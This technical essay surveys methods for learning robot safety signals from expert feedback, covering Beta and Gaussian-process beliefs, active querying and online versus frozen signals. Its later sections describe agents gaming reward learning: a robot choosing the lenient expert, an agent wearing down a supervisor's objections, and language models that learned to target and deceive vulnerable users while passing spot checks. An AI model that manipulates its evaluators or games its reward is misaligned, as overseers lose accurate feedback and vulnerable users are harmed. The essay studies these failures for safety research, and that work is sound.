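| Correction | Replaces the robot's action | Every other action in that state is unacceptable |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | The other action is unacceptable |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action | The robot's action is unacceptable if it differs |
| Gaze | Looks somewhere | Actions whose outcomes match the direction of the person's gaze are acceptable |

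The program first groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It then favours formats that have been informative, take little effort and are likely to get a reply, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. If nobody replies, it does not change its estimate of how informative the format is.

Some of the conclusions in the table are too strong, so the robot may learn mistakes from a feedback format that seems informative. If a person steers the robot right to avoid stairs on its left, the program also rules out going straight ahead. If both actions in a ranking are safe, the person picks one at random and the program still marks the other unacceptable. If both are unsafe, the program marks one of them acceptable.

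Anand and Saisubramanian found their approach efficient in four simulated domains. They assumed that every reply was immediate and accurate, and that the program started with accurate values for how much effort each format took and how likely the person was to reply. The approach is a reasonable way to ration a person's attention, but the results don't show how well it works when stops are late or corrections are mistaken.

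### What a blocked agent never shows

When an expert blocks an action, nobody finds out what it would have led to. Suppose an expert mistakes a shallow ramp for a step and keeps blocking the robot. The robot never crosses the ramp, so the expert never sees that it is safe, and the Blocker learns to repeat the mistake. Saunders and colleagues make unnecessary blocks more likely by setting the Blocker to stop doubtful actions, because they consider a missed catastrophe much worse. They loosen the setting only until the agent can learn its task, so unnecessary blocks that don't prevent learning may remain.

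Preventing a real catastrophe is worth the missing evidence. An expert doesn't need to see a robot fall down the stairs to know that the fall would have damaged it. The missing evidence matters more in doubtful cases, where the expert's prediction is least reliable and interventions are supposed to be most informative.

A simulator can supply some of it. Saunders and colleagues mention pretraining an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, and DROPJ lets a person drive into a simulated pothole to see what happens. But DROPJ's simulator learns from recordings of real driving. If the recordings contain few crashes, its predictions are likely to be poor for the actions an expert would have blocked.

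## The view that the distribution should be updated continuously by online learning

On this view, the safety preference distribution should be updated throughout training because an early version is unlikely to stay accurate. The agent can reach places nobody anticipated, its surroundings can change when someone moves the furniture, and experts can change their minds after watching a robot cross a stair landing.

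A small literature search in October 2026 found no published system that works this way, but it could easily have missed one. The 2025 follow-up by Shahrooei and Baheri uses no experts. The loop described next is therefore an illustration. Most of its parts have published counterparts, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

### One round in the corridor

Each round of the loop has six steps:

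- The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records its share of time in each state.
- Experts label some of the states it visited as safe or unsafe.
- The program updates its belief about each of those states.
- It turns the beliefs into a new target distribution.
- It recalculates the transport plan from the agent's distribution to the target.
- The policy trains with the new plan.

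The 2024 algorithm by Shahrooei and Baheri already acts, recalculates the plan and trains. The new parts are the labels, the beliefs and the changing target.

A Beta distribution is a convenient form for the beliefs. It describes uncertainty about a probability, in this case the probability that an expert would call a certain state safe. Its two parameters work like running counts. The program starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every probability as equally likely, and adds 1 to the first number for a safe label or 1 to the second for an unsafe one. After $n_s$ safe and $n_u$ unsafe labels, the mean is

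$$\frac{1+n_s}{2+n_s+n_u}$$

In the three-cell corridor without stairs, every cell has a mean of one half before anyone answers, so the target is one third each. The agent's shares of time are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the plan moves 0.167 from cell 0 to cell 1 and 0.133 from cell 1 to cell 2. Now suppose there is a loose cable in the middle cell, and the experts label each cell five times:

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
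|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe labels | 5 and 0 | 1 and 4 | 5 and 0 |
| Belief | Beta(6,1) | Beta(2,5) | Beta(6,1) |
| Mean | 6/7 | 2/7 | 6/7 |
| New target | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |

After the 15 labels arrive, the flow from cell 0 to cell 1 falls to 0.071 and the flow from cell 1 to cell 2 rises to 0.229. The transport cost, which is the sum of the two flows, stays at 0.3, so an engineer who watched only that cost would not notice that the labels had arrived.

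Under the 2024 update rule, each step earns a bonus in proportion to its flow. The agent therefore gains more than before for leaving the middle cell to the right, and less for entering it from the left. It still earns a bonus for stepping from a cell that was always labeled safe into the one with the cable, because it spends half its time in cell 0, whose target share is only 43%, and the optimal plan moves the surplus one cell at a time.

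The charges for each state, which are a sounder way to train the agent, don't change in this round. Both before and after the labels, each unit of time in cell 0 adds 2 to the transport cost relative to cell 2, and each unit in cell 1 adds 1. The labels matter only later, because they determine the shares of time at which the charges stop pushing the agent to the right. A plain cost function would change at once and charge the agent only for the middle cell.

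The loop also has to recalculate the plan every time the target changes. Shahrooei and Baheri (2025) reduce the computation by adding an entropy term, which favours plans that spread mass over many routes. The term also breaks ties between plans, which could otherwise make the bonuses fluctuate between rounds. With this term, the two-by-two block of squares has a single best plan, which splits the mass equally between horizontal and vertical moves.

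### How much a few labels are worth

A target built from means doesn't reflect how much evidence supports each mean. A cell with a single safe label and a cell with 13 safe and 6 unsafe labels both have a mean of 0.67, although there is almost no evidence about the first and good evidence that experts often object to the second.

One way to take this into account is to use a low quantile in place of the mean. The 5% quantile is the value that the true probability has only a 5% chance of falling below:

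| Labels | Mean | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 safe | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 5 safe | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 13 safe, 6 unsafe | 0.67 | 0.49 |

In the corridor, a target built from these quantiles gives the middle cell a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.14.

The difference is larger on a map where most states have no labels. Suppose experts have called 25 squares of a 225-square board safe five times each and have not judged the other 200. With means, the unjudged squares receive 82% of the target's weight, so the agent is supposed to spend most of its time on squares no expert has judged. With 5% quantiles, each unjudged square has little weight, but there are so many that together they still receive 40%.

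The designer could set their weight to zero, but then the agent has little reason to go anywhere new, and the experts never judge those squares. A high quantile instead draws the agent towards them. This might be sensible in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage, while a low quantile suits a real robot.

All these figures assume that the labels are independent. If one expert overlooks the cable five times, the program will still raise the cell's 5% quantile to 0.61.

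### Letting one label inform many states

Keeping separate counts for each position is useless for a robot arm with ten billion positions, because the expert could label only a tiny fraction of them and the rest would stay at Beta(1,1). Each label must also update the belief about similar states.

A Gaussian process does this by treating the unknown safety scores of all states as jointly normal, with a stronger correlation between states that are closer together. A common choice for the correlation is

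$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ sets how far the influence of an answer reaches. Let $\ell$ be 1 and let every score start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the program learns that cell 0 has a score of exactly 1, its estimate for cell 1 rises to 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The estimate for cell 2 rises to only 0.14, and its standard deviation hardly changes. The program thus keeps track of how little it knows about distant states without counting labels for each.

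The weakness is assuming that safety changes gradually. The landing and the first step of the staircase are next to each other, so labeling one safe raises the estimated safety of the other. The designer can reduce $\ell$, but then experts have to answer more questions.

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of belief on a real four-legged robot. The robot had to walk between obstacles while a safety filter corrected its commands. Four settings determine how cautious the filter is, and they have 13,310 possible combinations. In each round, the robot tried three combinations, and a user compared them and labelled each safe or unsafe. The program then updated a Gaussian process over the combinations, using a sigmoid model to allow for user mistakes in both the comparisons and the labels.

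It considered a combination for the next round only if

$$\hat r(a) + \lambda\,\sigma(a) > \beta$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the estimated score of combination $a$, $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and $\beta$ is the boundary between unsafe and safe. Cosner and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 and $\lambda$ to −0.5. A combination with an estimate of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1 is therefore out, but it comes in if better evidence reduces the standard deviation to 0.6. Under the normal distribution, the rule admits anything that the program considers at least 69% likely to be safe. This is lenient, and Cosner and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the filter gave some protection under every combination, so an unsafe choice was undesirable rather than catastrophic.

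The user gave feedback for 30 rounds in simulation, 7 in a laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass. These 120 trials were enough to choose among 13,310 combinations of settings. Settings derived from worst-case analysis were so cautious that the simulated robot made no progress, while the learned settings took it between the obstacles. Minor safety violations occurred along the way.

This is good evidence that a belief can keep changing on real hardware as a person answers. But the labels were about four controller settings, and each label covered a whole walk. Learning a belief over the states of a building would be a much larger problem. Cosner and colleagues also use one score for both safety and performance. If a user prefers a fast, unsafe walk to a slow, safe one, the comparison and the safety labels push the scores in opposite directions.

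Where safety does change abruptly, the program can keep a distribution over rules instead of scores, much as Poletti and colleagues' agent keeps a prior over cost functions. Suppose the experts' rule is to stay at least 1, 2 or 3 metres from any stairs, all equally likely at first, and that experts answer wrongly 10% of the time. If an expert calls a position 1.5 metres from the stairs unsafe and another at 2.5 metres safe, the probability of the 2-metre rule rises from 33% to 82%. The program can apply what it learned from those two labels to every staircase in the building, but it can't learn about wet floors from them because none of its three rules mentions wet floors.

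### Asking only what could change the decision

If experts label random steps, they mostly see the places where the agent spends its time. If the agent spends 1% of its steps beside a hazard, experts must label about 500 steps to get five labels for that spot. RLSF, a method from Chirra and colleagues, improves on this by having experts label new states, but a new state may still be irrelevant to what the agent should do.

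Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, choose questions by their effect on the final decision. Their program picks from a fixed list of options, such as ready-made controllers for a car. It knows the reward of each but has to learn from feedback which ones satisfy a safety constraint. For each option it keeps a range that very probably contains the true danger. For example, if the limit is 0.3:

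| Route | Reward | Range for the danger | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 to 0.9 | Rules it out as unsafe |
| B | 8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Asks more questions |
| C | 6 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Keeps it as the best safe route so far |
| D | 4 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Ignores it |

Route D has the widest range, so a program that queried the expert wherever it was most uncertain would query D. But C is already known to be safe and has a higher reward, so no answer about D could make D the best choice. The program stops when no route like B is left.

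Feedback about one option also helps with others, because the program assumes that danger is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d}{C_{\min}^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $C_{\min}$ is the distance between the limit and the option closest to it. If the closest option is half as far from the limit, the program needs four times as many answers.

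In a driving simulation with safe-or-unsafe feedback, the version with a mathematical guarantee needed about 100,000 answers. At ten seconds each, that is more than 11 days of nonstop answering. When Lindner and colleagues tuned the width of the ranges by trial and error, about 1,000 answers were enough, which would take under three hours. Above a certain width, the tuned version always found the right controller in their tests, but it has no guarantee. The standard ranges are valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used to calculate the ranges. The guaranteed version therefore works in rounds and discards its earlier answers before each new one. Another version keeps every answer, but its guarantee requires ranges wider by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, and it needed even more answers.

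These methods must also be allowed to try unsafe options. Lindner and colleagues tested a program that tried only options it already knew to be safe. It got stuck in every test except one they had built to suit it, and even there it needed many more questions. Trying unsafe options is fine for controllers in a simulator, but much less so for a loop that runs on a physical robot.

The approach suits a cost function better than a safety preference distribution. Lindner and colleagues can leave D unresolved because they need only the best safe option. A full distribution needs a weight for every state, and because the weights are divided by their total, an error in one changes all the others. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues more generally that reinforcement learning aims for a good policy, which does not require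 an accurate model of people's preferences everywhere. Learning the whole distribution means asking experts many questions whose answers will never affect the agent.

### Learning from accidents

An agent can also update a safety signal without experts by recording where things go wrong. This takes up nobody's time and can reveal hazards that every expert overlooked, but the agent learns about a hazard only after harm has occurred.

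The cliff-walking experiments in the 2025 paper by Shahrooei and Baheri give an idea of how much harm an agent can do while it learns online. Their agent learned about the cliff from the penalties for going over it. In the version with more traps, it failed 30 times on average on a 10 by 7 map. On a 30 by 21 map it failed 196 times, compared with 363 for Q-learning and 524 for SARSA. The method clearly helps, but 196 falls would be unacceptable for a physical robot.

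The same Beta counts could record accidents, with each uneventful visit counting as a safe label. If a robot falls from a certain ledge on 1% of its visits, the first fall will come after about 100 visits on average. After 99 uneventful visits, the mean for the ledge is 0.99, so the estimate of its safety is highest just before the accident. An expert could have called the ledge unsafe on first seeing it. Being 95% sure that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 visits without a fall.

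Even a correct estimate based on accident counts would make a poor target, because it ignores how bad an accident would be. A ledge with a 1% risk of a fall scores 0.99 and perfectly safe floor scores 1, so the two get almost the same weight. Experts usually consider severity when they label a state unsafe. Accidents and near misses are probably most useful as a check on the experts' labels. If the robot slips somewhere that every expert called safe, someone should look at that spot again.

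### Training on a target that keeps moving

If the target and the policy change at similar speeds, each is always adapting to an outdated version of the other. The usual remedy is timescale separation, in which one changes so slowly that it is effectively fixed while the other adapts.

Li and colleagues use this idea to prove that PbCRL, their method of learning costs from comparisons and labels, converges. The proof assumes that the cost function learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the Lagrange multiplier slowest, and that the ratio between successive speeds grows without limit. Step sizes of $t^{-0.6}$, $t^{-0.8}$ and $t^{-1}$ at step $t$ would give such ratios. At step 1,000, the cost function's step size is then about four times the policy's, which is about four times the multiplier's. By step 1,000,000, both ratios are about 16. The step sizes must also add up to infinity, so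 that training can't stall too early, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that random errors die out.

Under these conditions, the cost function in effect settles before the policy moves, and the policy settles before the multiplier moves. Li and colleagues conclude that training almost surely reaches a locally optimal policy. They also assume that the objective is smooth and the cost function always stays close enough to a stable solution to be drawn back to it.

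The conclusion is about the learned constraint, so it doesn't show that the policy is safe. The plain Bradley-Terry agent in the same paper also settled close to its learned threshold, but its true cost stayed well above the real threshold.

There is also a gap in the proof. It treats the policy's movement as descent on a single fixed function, which is correct if the cost function settles on the same answer whatever the policy does. But the new labels come from the policy's own trajectories, so a different policy can lead to a different cost function. The two could then chase each other in circles, and the proof doesn't rule this out. (The agent's influence over its own safety signal is also one of the main arguments for fixing the signal in advance.)

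The program follows the assumption only loosely. It updates the cost function once every $K$ rounds of policy training, so the policy changes while the cost function, which is assumed to learn faster, stays fixed. Each update makes several passes over the data, which gives the cost function some time to settle. This is a reasonable compromise, because experts can't answer as fast as a policy trains.

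In the Beta loop, the target instead changes more slowly than the policy. Once a cell has $n$ labels, one more label moves the mean by less than $1/n$, so the target slows down as labels accumulate while the policy keeps learning at its usual rate. This suits human experts better because their answers are scarce. But the policy still needs time to adjust after each change. With a learning rate of 0.1, a Q-learning entry needs 22 visits to close 90% of the gap to a new value. If the agent passes through a state once every ten episodes, that takes 220 episodes, or longer if the neighbouring entries are also out of date.

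The best evidence that updating helps comes from a comparison in which Li and colleagues froze the cost function after its initial training:

| Task and threshold | | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | True cost | 22.70 | 18.50 |
| | Return | 24.79 | 23.41 |
| Push, 35 | True cost | 37.48 | 34.86 |
| | Return | 3.77 | 3.20 |

In both tasks, updating brought the average cost from just above the threshold to just below it, but also lowered the return. The differences in Push are within the variation between runs. The updated version also had 2,000 more answers than the frozen version and could adjust its margin for unsafe trajectories. To show that the timing of the answers matters, the comparison would have to give the frozen version all 20,000 before training.

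### When old labels no longer apply

PbCRL keeps all its old labels when it adds new ones. That works while the experts' standards and the surroundings stay the same. But if a pipe started to leak above a cell with 100 safe labels, the experts would have to label the cell unsafe 101 times before its mean fell below one half.

A simple way to discount old labels is to multiply both label counts for a cell by 0.9 before adding each new label. The total count then never exceeds 10. A cell with a long record of safe labels has a mean of 0.92, and seven unsafe labels in a row bring it below one half. The drawback is that the distribution never becomes very narrow, however many labels are added. The 5% quantile for this cell is 0.76 before the unsafe labels, compared with 0.97 if 100 safe labels were all counted in full.

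Forgetting with each new label has no effect on a cell that the agent avoids, because that cell gets no new labels. If someone removes the cable from the middle of the corridor, the agent may never find out. The program could instead reduce all the counts by a tenth every round. The middle cell's mean then rises from 0.29 to 0.36 after ten rounds and 0.43 after twenty, so the agent gradually becomes willing to try it again. If the cable is still there, the agent steps on it, the experts object, and the cycle repeats. This keeps the target up to date without doing any harm in a simulator, but in a real building the agent would be running a dangerous test every few weeks.

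It is often better for the program to discard old labels only when it has a specific reason. If the experts adopt a stricter standard, they can tell the program to set aside the labels given under the old one. The program can also ask the experts about a run of surprising labels. Seven unsafe labels in a row for a cell that had always been labeled safe could mean that the floor has changed, the standard has changed or a different expert has started work. The program should discard the old labels only in the first two cases.

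An agent can behave unsafely because of its penalty even when the labels are accurate. Lindner and colleagues compared using the same driving preferences as a penalty subtracted from the reward and as a constraint. When three vehicles blocked the road, the car trained with the penalty tried to drive between them to keep up its speed, while the car trained with the constraint stopped. The penalty needed a different weight in each of three scenarios, but the same constraint worked in all of them. The 2024 algorithm uses a bonus with a fixed weight $\beta$, so it could fail in the same way after a change in the surroundings, and new labels would not fix that, however quickly the experts supplied them.

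## The view that the safety signal should be settled before the policy trains

The main argument for settling the safety signal first is that the agent cannot change it if the experts finish answering before the policy starts to train. If experts judge an agent while it trains, the agent's behaviour affects what they see and therefore what they answer. An agent that gets more reward under a lenient safety signal than under a strict one can then benefit from anything that makes the answers more lenient. This can happen even with careful experts if two of them disagree and the agent can choose which one to ask.

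### An agent that chooses whom to ask

A robot has to deliver a parcel, and the quickest route crosses the landing at the top of the stairs. Crossing earns a reward of 10, but if the landing counts as unsafe, a penalty of 10 cancels it. The longer route earns 4 in either case. Before setting out, the robot may visit one of two experts, which reduces its reward by 1, and the expert's answer permanently fixes the safety signal. If the robot visits neither, the program treats the two possible signals as equally likely.

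Suppose the robot already knows that expert A would call the landing safe and expert B would call it unsafe:

| Plan | Score if the landing counts as safe | Score if it counts as unsafe | Score under the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask A, then cross | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Ask B, then go round | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask nobody and cross | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask nobody and go round | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robot does best by asking A and then crossing. It already knows the answer, so it learns nothing by asking, and asking lowers its score by 1 under either signal. It asks because doing so makes the lenient signal the one that counts.

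The robot behaves worse if both experts would call the landing unsafe. Asking either expert leads to a score of at most 3, but crossing without asking still scores 5 under the learning rule, so the robot crosses without asking.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The example adapts one from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, where a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. They study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. Let $h$ be the complete record of an episode, and let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after that record. (The robot's two candidates for $R$ differ only in the cost of crossing.) The process is unriggable if the average reward function

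$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point in the episode onwards. Otherwise it is riggable. The robot's process is riggable because the landing counts as safe if the robot visits A and unsafe if it visits B.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The reward function has to depend only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not change:

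$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The robot's process would be uninfluenceable if both experts had inspected the landing and always gave the same answer. Whichever expert it visited, the robot would only learn what they had found.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. The swap leaves each goal with a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

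Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a larger set of possible environments, that has the same average reward function after every complete record and therefore the same optimal behaviour. This offers limited reassurance because the matching process may use reward functions that nobody intended. In the career example, one such function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

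Two further results concern the kind of waste shown in the table, where a plan does worse than another under every reward function the process could produce. If the process is unriggable, an optimal agent never chooses such a plan. If it is riggable, there is always a relabelling of the reward functions that would make the agent choose one. Without that relabelling, a riggable process doesn't necessarily cause harm. For example, if A's office were on the robot's way and the visit lost no reward, the robot would waste nothing, although it would still be choosing its own signal.

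The theorems assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the learning process, including all the relevant probabilities, and uses this knowledge to plan. Few trained agents have such knowledge, but trial and error can have the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a 4 by 3 grid, where money earns 10 for a future banker, a stethoscope earns 1 for a future doctor and each move costs 0.1. An ordinary agent follows the answer of the first parent it asks. A "counterfactual" agent follows the answer the mother would give if it walked straight to her, whether or not it does.

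| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the true reward is defined to follow the mother's answer. The more useful finding is that agents trained with ordinary Q-learning learned both to make the pointless visit and to avoid asking.

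It could do so because the experts' answers changed its rewards during the episodes it was learning from. Feedback between training rounds, as in RLSF and PbCRL, carries less of this risk. Each round of policy training keeps the safety signal fixed, so the agent gains nothing in that round from getting lenient labels for later. Behaviour that happens to deceive the experts can still get a low learned cost in the next round and become more common, but training doesn't direct the agent towards it in advance.

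Armstrong and colleagues compare the options to instructions about an envelope. If the agent has to maximise a reward function that someone sealed in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the learning process. If the reward function goes into the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. A third option is to have the agent maximise whatever the envelope would have contained if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can't tamper with that either, but it has to work out what would have happened. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and that avoiding this means settling a great deal in advance.

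### Experts whose standards change

The robot chose between two experts with settled views, but an agent may also change what an expert thinks. Suppose each crossing of the landing saves time worth 3, and the supervisor at first objects enough to give each crossing a penalty of 5. After three crossings, the supervisor gets used to them and drops the penalty. An agent scored by the supervisor's current standard loses 2 on each of the first three crossings and gains 3 on every later one. Its total over ten crossings is 15, so it gains by wearing down the supervisor's objections. Under the original standard, the total would be −20, and the agent would go around the landing.

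Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of this. A parameter $\theta$ describes the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change it. The designer then has to choose whose evaluation counts. Two of the options are

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

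The first sum uses the person's standard at each moment, and the second uses their standard at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of environments, that an agent using the first sum will influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the best long-run average reward is higher with influence than without. Planning less far ahead helps in this case but can make others worse. For example, clickbait raises engagement immediately but reduces trust later, so a recommender system that ignores the future is the most likely to promote it.

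The second sum describes a signal that designers learn once and then freeze. This removes the incentive to wear the supervisor down, but Carroll and colleagues show that it creates other problems. In one of their examples, Bob would rather not see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. If designers record his preferences after he has become a believer, an agent that maximises them will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will pull him back towards those beliefs if he changes his mind. Retraining on Bob's later preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

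A frozen signal can even lead an agent to change a person in a way the signal doesn't favour. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An agent that maximises his original preferences encourages him to become one, and he then finds that he hates it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, and each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious. Under the most cautious objective, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers would be the same whether the supervisor had stopped noticing a danger or had learned that the landing was safe all along.

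These objections to freezing matter most for agents that talk to people, since a robot that keeps away from stairs is unlikely to change anyone's values. But the evidence that trained systems manipulate their judges also comes from agents that talk. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a spot check on typical users would probably find nothing wrong. Because the users were simulated, how often this happens with real people remains unknown. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes only that training on human feedback "may" reward models for manipulating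 users.

As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes letting preferences change but limiting how far and how fast a system may shift them compared with a baseline policy. It suggests the Wasserstein distance, among other measures, for the size of the shift. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor. The limit is difficult to apply because it requires estimating how the same person would have developed under the baseline, which nobody observes.

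### Labelling dangers that nobody has visited

Experts who give feedback before training need examples of behavior to judge. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that generates these examples with a learned model of the environment. The model is first trained on recorded trajectories, and a program then uses it to generate hypothetical ones. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The agent starts work only when the person is satisfied with the result.

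The program looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- those on which the networks disagree most
- those with the highest predicted reward, which show the person what the agent would exploit
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which show what the networks consider unsafe
- those least like anything the person has already labelled

In each case it maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures one of these four qualities, $p(\tau)$ is how plausible the trajectory is under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If $\lambda$ is too low, people may see scenes they can't interpret. If it is too high, the program rarely shows them anything unusual.

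In a navigation task with a trap, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Baselines that could ask only about real trajectories learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The task made this almost inevitable, because training started in the corner opposite the trap and testing started close to it, while ReQueST could place hypothetical states anywhere on the map. Reddy and colleagues describe this part of the set-up as a sanity check. ReQueST also did better than the baselines in their car-racing test, which is fairer because training and testing used the same starting conditions. Simulated evaluators answered all the questions in both tasks.

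Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the test with people. The agent saw a simulated arena in first person and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe, and their 15,000 trajectories trained the learned model. One contractor then watched short clips from the model and drew a curve for each with the mouse, giving the reward from −1 to 1 at every moment. This took 8 hours for 500 random clips and 2 hours for 200 clips that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward. (At the 90 seconds per clip that Rahtz and colleagues also give, it would have taken 17.5 hours.)

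Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent, and all of the ReQueST falls were mistakes by the contractors. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case, though it learned to collect all three apples while the ReQueST agent averaged two. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with a fall and repeated the whole process, the final agent was about as safe as before. This is good evidence that people can teach an agent about an edge without any falls.

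Another version of the arena had two blocks, and the distance between them determined the standard agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent used a reward model that was settled in advance and that the blocks couldn't affect, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

The method only works if people can recognise danger in a generated clip, and it usually also needs states that are nearly unsafe. The reward can fall gradually as an agent nears a cliff, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it lets go. Some tasks also have too few people who can explore safely. Rahtz and colleagues mention helicopter flight, where 160 hours of careful exploration would be hard to collect.

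### Learning a policy without a cost model

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, also collect all the answers beforehand, but they do not learn a cost function. They reason that small errors in learned rewards and costs accumulate over the many steps of a long task, and that constrained reinforcement learning then adds more errors. Their method, PreSA, trains the policy directly on pairs of recorded segments. For each pair, an expert says which segment does the task better and labels each one safe or unsafe.

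PreSA scores a segment $\sigma$ by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ is to take its actions than a reference policy that imitates the recordings:

$$\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

PreSA subtracts the average score of all segments from a segment's score, then uses the same sigmoid as the Bradley-Terry model to convert the result into a probability that the segment is safe. For example, suppose the average score is 0 and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 1. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of a segment's three actions, the segment's score is 2.08 and its probability of being safe is 0.89. Training fits the task preferences subject to the constraint that the average probability of the correct safety label is at least $\delta$. Because the score is a sum over steps, PreSA can in principle attribute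 the unsafe label of a segment that ends at the stairs to its last step alone, and so avoid RLSF's mistake about the landing.

With 10,000 pairs labelled by a script, PreSA kept the average cost within the limit in 14 of the 17 tasks that Gong and colleagues tabulate. A version of Safe RLHF, which learned reward and cost models first, did so in about four. Some of that gap comes from the algorithm that trained the policy in the Safe RLHF version, which also exceeded the limit in many tasks when it had the true rewards and costs. The averages separate the two effects, on a scale where the limit is 1:

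| Group of tasks | Same algorithm with true rewards and costs | With learned models | PreSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 1.24 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| BulletGym | 1.00 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| MetaDrive | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.44 |

The average cost rose in all three groups when learned models replaced the true values, which supports Gong and colleagues' reason for leaving them out. PreSA gave up some return for safety, averaging less than the learned-model version in every group and only about half as much in BulletGym. In a small test with human feedback on two driving tasks, people judged 85% of PreSA's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for the Safe RLHF version.

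One advantage of settling the safety signal first is that other people can inspect it. PreSA loses this advantage by skipping the cost model. It produces a policy but no safety preference distribution or cost function, so an auditor can check only the training labels and the policy's behaviour.

### The reply that a frozen signal fails where the new policy goes

A safety signal can be accurate on its training data and still be useless for training a policy. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 routes, 200 of them unsafe, and the frozen signal misses only 1% of the unsafe ones. The signal then treats two unsafe routes as safe. If those two are also the quickest, the policy will take one of them every time.

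Gong and colleagues prove that PreSA's average safety score on $N$ labelled segments is close to its average on new segments from the same distribution, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With 20,000 segments and 95% confidence, sampling contributes about 0.01 to the gap, and the bound adds a term for the complexity of the policy class. They conclude that a policy that is safe on the data will very probably stay safe when deployed. But a policy that has learned to do the task better will produce segments from a different distribution, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

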